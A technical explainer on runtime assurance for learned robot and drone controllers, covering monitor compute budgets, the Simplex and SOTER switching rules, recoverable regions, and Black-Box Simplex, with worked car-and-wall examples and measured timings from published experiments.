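# Runtime monitors and fallback controllers for learned policies on robots and drones

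## What is being monitored, and why does the monitor get so little computing power?

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a robot's controller while the robot is working and overrides it when its next command would be unsafe. Interest in these monitors has grown because many robots and drones now take their commands from neural networks, which nobody can fully verify. Engineers leave the network unverified and concentrate on the monitor, a much smaller program that sits between the network and the motors.

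This arrangement is generally called runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) splits the control system in two. One part, the primary controller, pursues the task. The other part takes the machine's current state x and the primary controller's command u_des, and outputs the command that the motors receive, u_act. Its first objective is to keep the machine within its safety constraints and, subject to that, its second is to keep u_act as close to u_des as possible. This definition does not depend on how the primary controller works, so the primary controller could even be a human pilot. When it is a neural network, roboticists call it a policy.

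The monitor usually gets a small share of the machine's computing power and sometimes runs on a separate, much weaker chip. One reason is the work a drone's computers have to do from moment to moment.

### One cycle of the control loop

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a 966-gram racing drone that does all its computing on board. It beat three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, flying at up to 28 metres per second.

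Each cycle begins with the sensors. A gyroscope measures rotation 2,000 times a second, an accelerometer takes 1,000 readings a second, and a single camera delivers 90 images. None of them measures where the drone is. So the next job is to estimate the state, meaning the set of numbers that describe the drone's motion right now: position, velocity, orientation and so on. One neural network marks the pixels that belong to racing gates, and further software finds the gates' corners. Since the team knows the size and place of every gate, the corners reveal where the camera must be. A Kalman filter then merges that position with the inertial readings. (A Kalman filter predicts the state from a model of the motion, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving uncertain measurements less weight.)

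The policy, a network with three layers of 64 neurons, then turns the state estimate directly into motor commands, with no conventional controller in between. The motors change speed, the drone moves, and the loop starts again.

This policy runs 500 times a second, so its control period, the time from one command to the next, is 2 milliseconds. Each command has a deadline, the latest moment at which it is still of use, which is normally the end of the period. Whether the software always meets the deadline depends on its worst-case execution time: the longest the code can take on that particular processor, whatever the input. On a single processor that does everything once per period, the condition is

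C_estimate + C_policy + C_monitor ≤ T

where each C is a worst-case execution time and T is the control period. The monitor gets what the other two leave over. It can also run less often, with a longer monitor period Δ of its own, but then some commands go out unchecked. On the MonoRace drone's 480 MHz flight controller, T amounts to 960,000 clock cycles. At top speed the drone covers almost 6 centimetres in that time, and about 31 centimetres between two camera images.

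Even a delay of a few periods can visibly affect flight. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) saw some of their drones bob slowly up and down and suspected communication delays. They reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity measurement by 10 to 30 milliseconds.

The state estimate can also be wrong. Bahnam and colleagues lost several flights because hard manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, and the false readings threw off the Kalman filter. A monitor that relied on the same estimate would have been checking the wrong state. The team added a small monitor that compares the measured acceleration with the value predicted by a model of the drone, and substitutes the prediction when the gap passes a threshold. One of their policies completed two of four flights without this monitor and all three flights with it, which is encouraging, but seven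 flights is a small sample.

### The hardware

The cheapest class of computer on these machines is the microcontroller, a single chip that holds a processor and its memory. PX4's manual page for a current flight controller, the *Holybro Pixhawk 6X*, lists a 480 MHz processor with 1 MB of working memory. Very small drones have less. In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) flew 47-gram Crazyflie drones through obstacle courses with all of the software running on one 168 MHz core with 192 KB of memory.

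Larger drones add a companion computer, a second machine that usually runs Linux. According to *Companion Computers*, from the open-source autopilot project PX4, the microcontroller runs the core flight and safety code on a small real-time operating system, while the companion runs features that need more computing power, such as collision prevention. At least one safety function therefore already depends on the machine with less predictable timing.

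An embedded graphics processor does the parallel arithmetic that neural networks need, and is often part of the companion computer. The MonoRace drone uses an NVIDIA Jetson module for vision and runs the policy on the microcontroller. Some products combine the companion computer and the autopilot on one board, such as the one described in PX4's *ModalAI VOXL 2*, whose companion computer has eight cores.

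The Jetson figures below come from NVIDIA's specifications for the Orin modules and its datasheet for the newer Thor. The microcontroller power figures are typical values for the chip alone.

| Class | Example | Processor clock | Working memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | Crazyflie 2.1 | 168 MHz | 192 KB | under 1 W |
| Microcontroller | Pixhawk 6X | 480 MHz | 1 MB | under 1 W |
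| Companion computer with graphics processor | Jetson Orin Nano | 1.7 GHz | 4–8 GB | 7–25 W |
| Companion computer with graphics processor | Jetson Orin NX | 2.0 GHz | 8–16 GB | 10–40 W |
| Large embedded graphics processor | Jetson Thor T5000 | 2.6 GHz | 128 GB | 40–130 W |

A Thor's processor runs only about five times as fast as a Pixhawk's, but the Thor has well over 100,000 times the memory, plus 2,560 graphics cores, while the Pixhawk has none. A microcontroller can therefore do a fair amount of simple arithmetic on time, but it cannot hold a large network.

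NVIDIA (2026) announced an entry-level module for small machines, the Jetson Orin Nano 2, with twice the inference performance of its predecessor, or equal performance at 40% lower power. It goes on sale in the first half of 2027. Extra capacity tends to go to perception and navigation. The delivery-drone company Wing is exploring the module for both tasks in real time, according to *Nvidia doubles compute for entry-level edge robotics with Jetson Orin Nano 2* (Dotson, 2026).

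### How large is the thing being monitored?

Whether the monitor is much weaker than the policy depends heavily on the robot. The RAPTOR policy of Eschmann and colleagues has 2,084 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It flew ten different quadrotors, from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, and took less than 10% of the available computing power on even the weakest. A rival policy with 114,872 parameters would not run on any of the ten without extra hardware. On drones like these, the monitor is not much weaker than the policy, and a monitor that solves a modest optimisation problem in every cycle could easily need more arithmetic than the policy does.

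Many robot arms and humanoids now run much larger policies called vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The start-up Physical Intelligence built its π0.7 from a four-billion-parameter language model and an 860-million-parameter network that generates the motions, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. That is more than two million times the size of the RAPTOR policy. The model in *ScaleVLA* (2026) has 552 billion parameters and needs four data-centre graphics processors, so it would have to run off the robot.

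A model's size is a poor guide to its speed, though. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) covers 18 open VLAs on two embedded computers, and parameter count explained at most 15% of the variance in running time. Running time depended on how many times the model had to iterate to generate an action. *H-VLA* (2026) compares models including a 7.7-billion-parameter one that takes 103 milliseconds per call on a desktop graphics card and a 5.5-billion-parameter one that takes 420.

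All of these models are slow by a drone's standards. Even with the speed-ups in *rMuscle* (2026), three popular VLAs run at between 13 and 20 calls a second on a Jetson Thor. Robots can work at this rate because each call returns an action chunk, which *VLALagBench* (2026) defines as a sequence of future actions. In one of its examples, the model produces ten actions and the robot carries out the first five before switching to a new chunk.

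This gives a small monitor one advantage. A microcontroller on a 2-millisecond cycle could check things like joint speeds or the distance to a wall about 37 times while the slowest of those three VLAs computes a single chunk. But to check whether the gripper is reaching for the wrong cup, the monitor would need the camera images, and processing them takes the kind of hardware the policy is already using.

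### Why the monitor's share is small

Monitors get little computing power partly because of physical limits. A drone's computers drain the same battery that keeps it in the air, and nearly all the power they use becomes heat that the drone has to shed. These limits constrain the policy first. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) gives calculated minimum times for one call of a rover's policy of 108 milliseconds on a 575-watt desktop card and 340 milliseconds on a 130-watt Jetson Thor. The Thor is slower because it moves data to and from memory at less than a sixth of the desktop card's rate, even though its arithmetic is slightly faster in that comparison. A monitor on the same module would share that memory, so the monitor and the policy could slow each other down even if the monitor's own calculations were trivial.

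The smallest drones have almost no computing power to spare for a monitor. Chiu and colleagues report a computational overhead of 30% for their system, which they describe as the upper limit for meeting its scheduling deadlines. They note that a runtime safety filter, a monitor that replaces unsafe commands with nearby safe ones, adds to the load because its guarantees hold only if it runs at a high frequency. They used their own filter only during training. For comparison, they cite GLAS, an earlier system with such a filter, which ran at 40 Hz on a Crazyflie, and a later policy without one, which reached 1,000 Hz. The two systems use different networks, so the filter does not account for the whole difference.

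A safety monitor must have a known maximum response time, and more electrical power would not guarantee one. Published speeds for large policies are nearly always averages of some kind. The rover's policy, for example, has a median latency of 225 milliseconds on the desktop machine, so half of the calls take at least that long, and the median does not show how long the slowest could take. Engineers can calculate a maximum for a short program with fixed-length loops on a simple chip. This is far harder on a Linux machine with many cores, because the operating system may pause the program at an awkward moment and other software competes for memory. Running the monitor on a microcontroller makes its timing more predictable but limits how large the monitor can be.

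The remaining reason is verification, which would matter even if computing power were unlimited. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" at a probability of 10⁻⁹, which Hobbs and colleagues interpret as one in a billion flight hours. Anything more likely has to meet stringent safety requirements. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate that failure rate by flying. Learned policies are also far less reliable than that. The MonoRace team's most reliable network succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights, although the team attributes most of the mishaps to hardware and development problems.

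Runtime assurance lets engineers prove things about the monitor instead of the learned policy. Hobbs and colleagues argue that this proof gets no harder as the policy grows, and that engineers need not repeat it when they retrain the policy. But the monitor, the fallback controller that takes over from the policy, and the operating system they run on must all be simple enough to prove things about. Engineers call all of this the trusted code, and every line they add to it is another line to review, test and perhaps prove correct. A monitor with a billion parameters might well catch more failures, but it would be another network that nobody can verify. The small computing budget is therefore partly a choice. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the policy itself, even with a monitor.

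### What a monitor can do, and how it can be wrong

When a check fails, the monitor can respond in three ways. It can switch to the fallback controller, as in the Simplex architecture. It can replace the command with the nearest one that passes the check and leave the policy in charge. Or it can stop the robot or call a person for help, which is the usual response when a failure detector finds that a robot is failing at its task but cannot supply a better action. Stopping is harder for a drone than for an arm bolted to a table, because a drone falls if its motors stop.

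A monitor can also be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an intervention in a run that would have gone well without it. False alarms waste time and make the robot less useful, and operators who see too many of them may switch the monitor off. The false alarm rate is easy to misread because it can refer to whole runs or to single moments. A monitor that checks 500 times a second makes 1.8 million checks an hour, so even if only one check in a million raises a false alarm, the robot will have nearly two false alarms every hour.

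A missed failure is the opposite error, where the monitor does not intervene in time to stop the robot from failing or doing damage. The two errors trade off against each other. A monitor that never lets the robot move will miss no failures, so a detection rate means very little without a false alarm rate.

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still rescue the machine. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it has not broken a rule yet, but it will hit the wall in about 14 milliseconds, and no brakes could stop it before then. An alarm at that point would be correct but too late to help.

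## How does a Simplex architecture decide when to switch to the fallback?

Long before robots ran on neural networks, engineers had worked out how early a monitor has to step in. The Simplex architecture switches control between an unverified controller and a simpler trusted one. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it in the 1990s so that factories and defence systems could change their control software without shutting down.

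### From software upgrades to neural networks

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a way to improve the yield and quality of its product. The software change was small, but the line manager opposed it. The technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify the code had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars.

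The usual protection against computer failures is to run copies of the software on several machines and take the majority output. This does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the machines, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

Simplex lets two controllers issue different commands as long as both meet the same requirements. The new controller runs the plant while a trusted one stands by, and the monitor checks the plant's state instead of comparing the controllers' outputs. The trusted software handles the new controller's communication with the rest of the system, so it can cut the new controller off. It can also run at a higher priority, so that new code stuck in a loop does not use up the trusted software's processor time.

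The group demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor has to keep upright. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it was running and to add any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. They presented it to control engineers that August in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998).

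In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) turned from upgrades to the reliability of complex software in general. Sha's 2008 position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified routine prevents it from doing anything to the items except rearranging them, then checks in a single pass that they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. Anything could take the fast program's place, even a person sorting by hand.

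A robot's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha points out that the monitor only has to check that a command would leave the machine in a state that the simple controller can still stabilise. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and lets the rest through. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its sophisticated normal flight controller gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

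*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) lists the usual parts of a Simplex design as an advanced controller (here, the learned policy), a baseline controller (the fallback) and a decision module (the monitor). The advanced controller can be a neural network without any change to the design, since Simplex never relied on that controller being good.

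### Why a safe present state is not enough

A monitor that checked only whether the machine is safe now would usually act too late, as with the car two feet from a wall. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, gives the example of a slower car moving at 3 metres per second towards a wall 3 metres away. Under Crenshaw's stricter condition, the complex controller stays in charge only if its current command would not prevent the simple controller from ensuring safety later.

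This leads to the central concept of the whole design, the recoverable region. It is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. If Crenshaw's car can brake at b metres per second squared, and the fallback simply brakes, a state with speed v and distance d from the wall is recoverable when

d ≥ v² / 2b

With b = 3, a car moving at 3 metres per second needs 1.5 metres to stop. At that speed, a car 1 metre from the wall is still safe but no longer recoverable. The recoverable region depends on the machine and the fallback, not on the policy, so better brakes would enlarge it.

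The policy keeps control between checks, so a system that is in a recoverable state at one check may leave the recoverable region before the next. Phan and colleagues describe two tests that account for this. Every state the system could reach before the next check must be safe, and every state it could be in at the time of that check must be recoverable. If either test fails, the monitor switches to the fallback.

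Finding the recoverable region is the difficult part. For a car approaching a wall, school physics is enough. For a pendulum, engineers usually look for a Lyapunov function, a number calculated from the state that always falls while the fallback is in control. A common choice is xᵀPx, a weighted sum of products of pairs of state variables, where x lists the variables and P is a fixed table of weights. It is zero at the balance point and grows as the state moves away from it. The states with xᵀPx < 1 form an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse.

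*Verified Switched Control System Design* (2014), slides from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, summarises how Seto and Sha calculated such an ellipsoid in 1999. The engineer supplies a linear model of the machine, x′ = Ax + Bu, where u is the command, and the limits the machine must respect. Solving a type of optimisation problem called a linear matrix inequality then gives both P and a fallback of the form u = Kx. Under that fallback xᵀPx keeps decreasing, so a system that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside, where no state breaks a limit. The method picks the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the recoverable region, so some recoverable states remain outside it. This makes the monitor more cautious than necessary, but not unsafe.

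Other methods use differently shaped boundaries. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* finds a function whose zero level encloses states from which the fallback guarantees recovery, and says this takes less computation than exploring the state space. Systems with many state variables remain difficult. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that most methods for designing safe controllers rely on simplified symbolic versions of the dynamics, and that the number of states these must cover explodes as the system grows.

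### The SOTER switching rule

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, in *SOTER* (2019), turned these ideas into a precise rule and a theorem. SOTER is a programming framework for robots. The programmer declares a policy, a fallback, a monitor period Δ, a set of safe states φ_safe, and a smaller set inside it, φ_safer. SOTER's compiler then generates the monitor, which reads the current state s once every Δ and applies this rule:

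- If the policy is in control, switch to the fallback when Reach(s, ∗, 2Δ) is not wholly inside φ_safe.
- If the fallback is in control, return control to the policy when s is inside φ_safer.

Reach(s, ∗, 2Δ) is the set of all states the system could pass through in the next 2Δ, starting from s. The asterisk means that the commands can be anything. The monitor therefore switches if any sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe set within two monitor periods.

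The rule covers the next two periods because there are two delays. After a successful check, the monitor next checks Δ later. If it then decides to switch, the fallback may take up to another Δ to issue its first command, since it also runs periodically. In 1995, Sha and colleagues found a similar delay in the version of Simplex that ran on three computers, where the other two would remove a misbehaving leader within twice the longest sampling period after its misbehaviour became detectable.

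Some invented numbers show the effect on Crenshaw's car. Suppose it can accelerate at a = 2 metres per second squared and brake at b = 3, and that Δ is 0.1 seconds. The worst thing the policy can do is to accelerate towards the wall for the full 2Δ, so the monitor leaves it in control only if

d ≥ 2Δv + ½a(2Δ)² + (v + 2Δa)² / 2b

At 3 metres per second, the car could travel 0.64 metres and speed up to 3.4 metres per second before the fallback starts braking. It would then need another 1.93 metres to stop, so the monitor switches when less than 2.57 metres remain, instead of 1.5 metres.

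In the worst case, the car needs all of that extra distance. Suppose it passes a check at 2.57 metres and the policy then accelerates as hard as it can. At the next check, the car is 2.26 metres from the wall and moving at 3.2 metres per second, so the monitor switches to the fallback. If the fallback's first command takes another 0.1 seconds, the car starts braking 1.93 metres from the wall, at 3.4 metres per second, and stops just short of it.

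### What the fallback has to satisfy

SOTER's guarantee depends on several conditions, which Desai and colleagues call well-formedness:

- **Timing.** The monitor runs every Δ, and the policy and the fallback each run at least that often. The policy and the fallback control the same outputs.
- **Safety of the fallback.** If the system is anywhere in φ_safe and the fallback is in control, the system stays in φ_safe forever.
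- **Recovery.** From anywhere in φ_safe, the fallback brings the system into φ_safer within a finite time and keeps it there for at least Δ, long enough for a check to find it there.
- **Safe return.** From anywhere in φ_safer, no sequence of commands can take the system out of φ_safe within 2Δ.

The condition on the fallback's safety in effect requires φ_safe to be a recoverable region. For the car, φ_safe cannot be "not touching the wall", because no fallback could prevent a crash from a centimetre away at full speed. The safe set has to take speed into account or leave enough room around every obstacle to stop.

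The theorem states that if the conditions hold and the system starts out properly, then at every moment either the fallback is in control and the state is in φ_safe, or the policy is in control and no commands could take the system out of φ_safe within the next Δ. The system is safe in both cases.

When a check passes, the system will stay in φ_safe for the next 2Δ, whatever the policy does. At least Δ of that time remains at the next check. If that check also passes, the guarantee is renewed for 2Δ from that point. If it fails, the fallback takes over within the remaining Δ, while the system is still in φ_safe, and keeps it safe indefinitely. When the policy later regains control, the safe-return condition again guarantees that the system will stay in φ_safe for a full 2Δ.

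The proof does not use the recovery condition, so the robot would still be safe without it, but it might never get back to its task. For example, a fallback that can only brake might leave the car parked a few centimetres from the wall, too close for the policy to be allowed to drive. To recover, the fallback would also need to be able to reverse.

The policy can remain a black box because the conditions don't depend on how it chooses its commands. Reach covers every command the policy could issue, regardless of the network's size. The engineers do need to know the full range of possible commands, because the theorem doesn't hold if the policy can send the motors a command outside the assumed range. A simple limiter on the output can normally prevent this.

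This makes the monitor conservative. Because it allows for the policy accelerating into the wall at any moment, it switches to the fallback in many situations that an excellent policy would have handled well. Desai and colleagues mention that engineers could make the monitor less conservative by analysing what the policy would do, but they could then no longer treat the policy as a black box.

The theorem also assumes that the state estimate is accurate within known bounds. In their drone study, Desai and colleagues assumed fixed obstacles in known positions and no wind. The timing condition can fail in practice too. Every crash in their simulations happened because the software ran the fallback too late after the monitor had switched. The theorem requires a proven fallback, but *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) tries to remove that requirement.

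### How the check becomes cheap, and when control goes back

In each cycle, a small processor would be far too slow to calculate every state that a drone could reach, but most of the work can happen in advance. Desai and colleagues used an existing toolbox to compute the region around the obstacles from which the drone could collide within 2Δ. If the obstacles are fixed, a monitor could store that region and only check whether the drone is inside it.

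Their battery monitor needs even less. Its fallback is a planner that lands the drone. Let c be the current charge, c_land the charge needed to land from the greatest height the drone can safely reach, and c_max the most that any commands could use up in 2Δ. The monitor switches when

c − c_max < c_land

which takes one subtraction and one comparison. If landing takes 10% of the charge and the worst commands could use 1%, the drone starts to land when its charge drops below 11%. A check of the present state would have waited for an empty battery. Since a battery drains slowly compared with the drone's movements, this monitor can have a longer Δ than the one that prevents collisions.

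The drone then returns to its normal planner only once the battery is above 85%. The gap between the two thresholds keeps control from switching back and forth. If φ_safer reached almost to the switching boundary, the policy could regain control and lose it again within a few checks as the robot drifted back across the boundary. A smaller φ_safer avoids this but leaves the slower fallback in control for longer. A longer Δ also reduces performance, because it moves the switching boundary further from danger. Desai and colleagues left the choice of φ_safer and Δ to the programmer.

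### A pendulum with a sub-microsecond check

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a complete system of this kind and measured its timing. They first used it on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm and a pole pivots freely at the arm's end. The controller has to keep the pole upright by moving the arm. The state consists of the angles of the arm and the pole and how fast each is changing.

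The policy and the monitor run on one chip, in separate virtual machines that a hypervisor isolates from each other. The policy runs under Linux with three processor cores and 2 GB of memory. The monitor and the fallback run on a small real-time operating system with one core and 256 MB. Linux receives the state through a shared channel and sends back a suggested command. Because only the real-time side can access the sensors and the motor, a crash or a break-in on the Linux side cannot drive the motor directly.

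The policy is tiny, with 769 parameters, and the team trained it in simulation with an evolutionary algorithm. The fallback is simpler still: it multiplies the four errors in the state by four fixed numbers and adds them up. To find where this fallback works, the team fitted the largest ellipsoid they could inside the region from which it brings the pole back upright. They call xᵀPx the instability index. The monitor's rule has two thresholds:

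- If the policy is in control and xᵀPx reaches 1, switch to the fallback.
- If the fallback is in control and xᵀPx drops below 0.1, return control to the policy.

Nesti and colleagues chose the value 0.1 by experiment. The index grows with the square of the distance from the balance point, so the fallback has to bring the state to within about 32% of the distance from that point to the boundary before the policy can resume. In the run they plot, somebody pushes the pendulum and the policy starts to lose control of it. The monitor switches to the fallback, which steadies the pole, and then the policy takes over again.

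The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and the control task every 4. The monitor also checks that a fresh command has arrived from Linux, so it can switch to the fallback when the policy is late as well as when the pendulum's state is unsafe. The timings below come from 10,000 measurements.

| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the instability index | 0.17 µs | 0.38 µs |
| Decide which controller is in charge | 0.11 µs | 3.12 µs |
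| Full path through Linux and the network | 289 µs | 3,976 µs |

The path through the network took up to about 10,000 times as long as calculating the index. With four state variables, calculating the index xᵀPx always takes about 20 multiplications and 15 additions. The network is not large, so its size can hardly explain why the time for its path varied by a factor of 14. Nesti and colleagues attribute this sort of variation to software designed for good average speed. The check for late commands is important because the slowest measurement was only 24 microseconds short of the 4-millisecond deadline, and a slower run is still possible after 10,000 measurements.

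### The missing prediction

The pendulum's monitor does not guarantee stability, as Nesti and colleagues acknowledge, because it checks only whether the current state is inside the ellipsoid. Between two checks, one bad command could in principle move the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which the fallback cannot recover. To guarantee stability, the monitor would have to simulate the system one step ahead and test the predicted state instead.

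They left out this prediction step partly because time and computing resources were tight. They also argued that the ellipsoid is a rough underestimate of the true recoverable region, so a state slightly outside it should still be recoverable. The problem never occurred in their extensive experiments, but they add that designers of such systems should still take the prediction into account.

The argument about the margin is plausible, and the team tested the ellipsoid in simulation by sampling points on its boundary and varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found no point from which the fallback failed. But they acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee, and the test does not show how far outside the ellipsoid a bad command could push the pendulum. The delay is also longer than a single monitor period, because a bad command may act for 2 milliseconds before the next check,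 and the fallback's first command may then wait up to 4 milliseconds for the control task. A SOTER-style prediction would therefore have to cover about the next 6 milliseconds.

Saving time seems the weakest of the reasons for leaving out the one-step prediction. With a linear model of the pendulum, the prediction would take a few dozen extra operations. The monitor would only have to try the two extreme motor commands, because the index is always highest at one end of the range. Judging by the measured times, this might add about a microsecond to a task that runs every 2,000 microseconds. Simulating the full nonlinear equations would take longer, and a linear prediction would need an allowance for its own errors. Still, a small processor could probably have run some version of the prediction.

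### A rover with speed zones

Nesti and colleagues also tested the architecture on a self-driving wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 metres long, with a left and a right turn. Writing equations that cover everything a rover might encounter is much harder than modelling a pendulum, so this monitor has no calculated recoverable region. It uses a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The lidar returns up to 300,000 points every 100 milliseconds, and the trusted software reduces them to three distances: straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. The policy, a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, steers using the same three distances. The camera is used only to detect a QR code that marks the end of the course. The monitor does not use it because distance estimates from cameras are less accurate.

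The fallback on this rover is mostly a speed limiter. The monitor divides the space around the rover into zones and limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the inner zone it stops the rover, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the policy can drive again.

The team set the limits by experiment because the rover's wheels slip on the corridor floor. To test the zones ahead of the rover, they replaced the policy's output with a constant command close to the top speed of about 3 metres per second and sent the rover towards an obstacle. The zones slowed the rover and stopped it in time. They play the same role as the recoverable region on the pendulum, but the evidence for them comes from one rover on one floor. On a more slippery floor, the same zones might be too small.

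In normal driving the policy never exceeds 1 metre per second, so the speed limits have no effect and only the stop can affect it. For a harder test, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor triggered a stop within one lidar period (100 milliseconds), during which the rover travels at most 10 centimetres at its normal speed.

The team then simulated an attack through the internet connection on the Linux side, which doubled the policy's speed output to as much as 2 metres per second. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training. It entered the outer zone repeatedly and the middle zone briefly. The monitor limited its speed each time, and the rover reached the end of the course without stopping. Nesti and colleagues concede that this may not be a proper cyberattack. They plot only one run of each test, which shows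 that the mechanism works but not how often it would fail.

The simulated attack also violated an assumption the team had made about the policy, although a black-box design is supposed to need none. The corridor is only about 2 metres wide, and side zones large enough for full speed would have caused many false stops. The team therefore made the side zones smaller, assuming that the policy's output could not exceed 1 metre per second. The rover did not hit a wall in that run, but the team had tested only the front zones at high speed.

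## What if nobody has proved the fallback safe?

For many robots, including the rover in the corridor, nobody has calculated a recoverable region. Simplex normally requires a fallback proved safe from every state in which the policy may be in control. Such a proof is often infeasible for machines with nonlinear dynamics.

### Why the proof is hard

Seto and Sha's method of calculating a fallback and its ellipsoid works for linear machines with linear limits. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues write in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* that there is no equally direct method when the dynamics or the limits are nonlinear. A quadrotor is nonlinear because it moves sideways by tilting. A linear model fits it well near hover but poorly in a steep bank, where the fallback might have to take over.

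Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the exact set of states from which a machine can stay safe, and it handles nonlinear dynamics. But the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*. On a grid with ten values per variable, the pendulum's four variables give 10,000 points, while a quadrotor's 12 give a trillion. The technique also needs a model that is accurate everywhere, and models are least reliable at the limits of a machine's abilities, such as when a car's tyres start to slide.

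Some of the most capable fallbacks are also the hardest to analyse. Model-predictive control, for example, plans a sequence of commands by solving an optimisation problem, carries out the first command and then plans again. If the problem is nonlinear, the solver may return a poor plan, and a safety proof would have to cover every such case.

Engineers can avoid this problem by choosing a fallback simple enough to prove safe. In the research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), control still passes to a verified safe controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe another approach, in which engineers assume nothing about the fallback. During operation, the software calculates where the fallback would take the machine, and the machine can always revert to the last trajectory the software found to be safe.

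### A plan in store

Black-Box Simplex is a worked-out version of this second approach. It appeared in outline in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, and Sheikhi and colleagues give the full theory. The monitor always keeps a stored sequence of commands, s, that would keep the machine safe from now on. Each control step then goes as follows:

1. The policy proposes a single command, z.
2. The fallback proposes a sequence, t, that starts with z and continues with its own commands for bringing the machine to safety.
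3. The monitor checks t. If t passes, it replaces s. Otherwise the monitor keeps s.
4. The monitor sends the first command of the stored sequence to the motors and removes it from the sequence. If only one command is left, the monitor keeps it and repeats it.

The motors receive the policy's command whenever a new sequence passes. Each time one fails, they receive the next command from an older plan instead, until a new sequence passes and the policy regains control.

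The check is for a sequence of commands that Sheikhi and colleagues call permanently safe. A sequence is permanently safe if the machine stays within its limits while carrying it out and then repeating the last command forever, under any disturbance within an assumed range. No monitor can simulate forever, so the sequence needs an ending that is easy to prove safe. A car could pull over and stop, and a drone could land. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, but they could fly in circles that do not intersect.

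In another example with Crenshaw's car, using the same invented accelerations and a control step of 0.1 seconds, the car is 2.2 metres from the wall and moving at 2.8 metres per second when the policy commands acceleration. The fallback generates a sequence of one step of acceleration followed by ten steps of braking. In simulation, the car reaches 3 metres per second with 1.91 metres left and needs 1.5 metres to stop, so the monitor stores the sequence and lets the car accelerate. At the next step, the policy commands acceleration again. That would leave the car 1.60 metres from the wall when it needs 1.71 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the new sequence. It sends the first braking command from the stored sequence instead, and the car stops 0.41 metres from the wall.

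SOTER's rule would have switched to the fallback before the first of these steps, because it allows for two periods of the worst possible commands, while this check covers one period of a known command. Part of this gain would be lost in practice, because the formal model assumes the calculations take no time. A real monitor would have to start its check from the state it predicts for the moment when the command takes effect.

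### Why two bad controllers can still be safe

The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the stored sequence is permanently safe from the current state. If the monitor accepts a new sequence, that one is also permanently safe, because a correct monitor accepts only permanently safe sequences. If the monitor rejects it, the robot keeps the old one. Either way, the first command leads to a safe state from which the rest of the sequence is permanently safe. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

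This argument holds however bad the policy and the fallback are, even if both send random numbers. It also holds when a check runs out of time, because the monitor can treat a timeout as a rejection and continue with the stored plan. But the code that sends the stored commands must never be late. Sheikhi and colleagues suggest time limits for the two controllers and, for more protection, separate hardware.

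The theorem assumes that the machine starts with a permanently safe sequence and that the monitor accepts only permanently safe ones. The first condition is much easier to meet than the usual demand on a fallback, because the sequence has to work from only one state. For a robot that starts at rest, the sequence can be to stay put. The second condition depends on an accurate model of the machine and a correct range for the disturbances. The trusted code therefore includes the model and the code that runs it, but no longer the fallback.

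Since a monitor that rejected everything would satisfy the safety theorem, Sheikhi and colleagues also prove a second theorem, on transparency, which gives conditions under which the policy's command reaches the motors at every step:

- From every state the machine encounters, the policy's command leads to a state from which some permanently safe sequence exists.
- The fallback always finds a permanently safe sequence that starts with the policy's command, if there is one.
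- The monitor accepts every permanently safe sequence.

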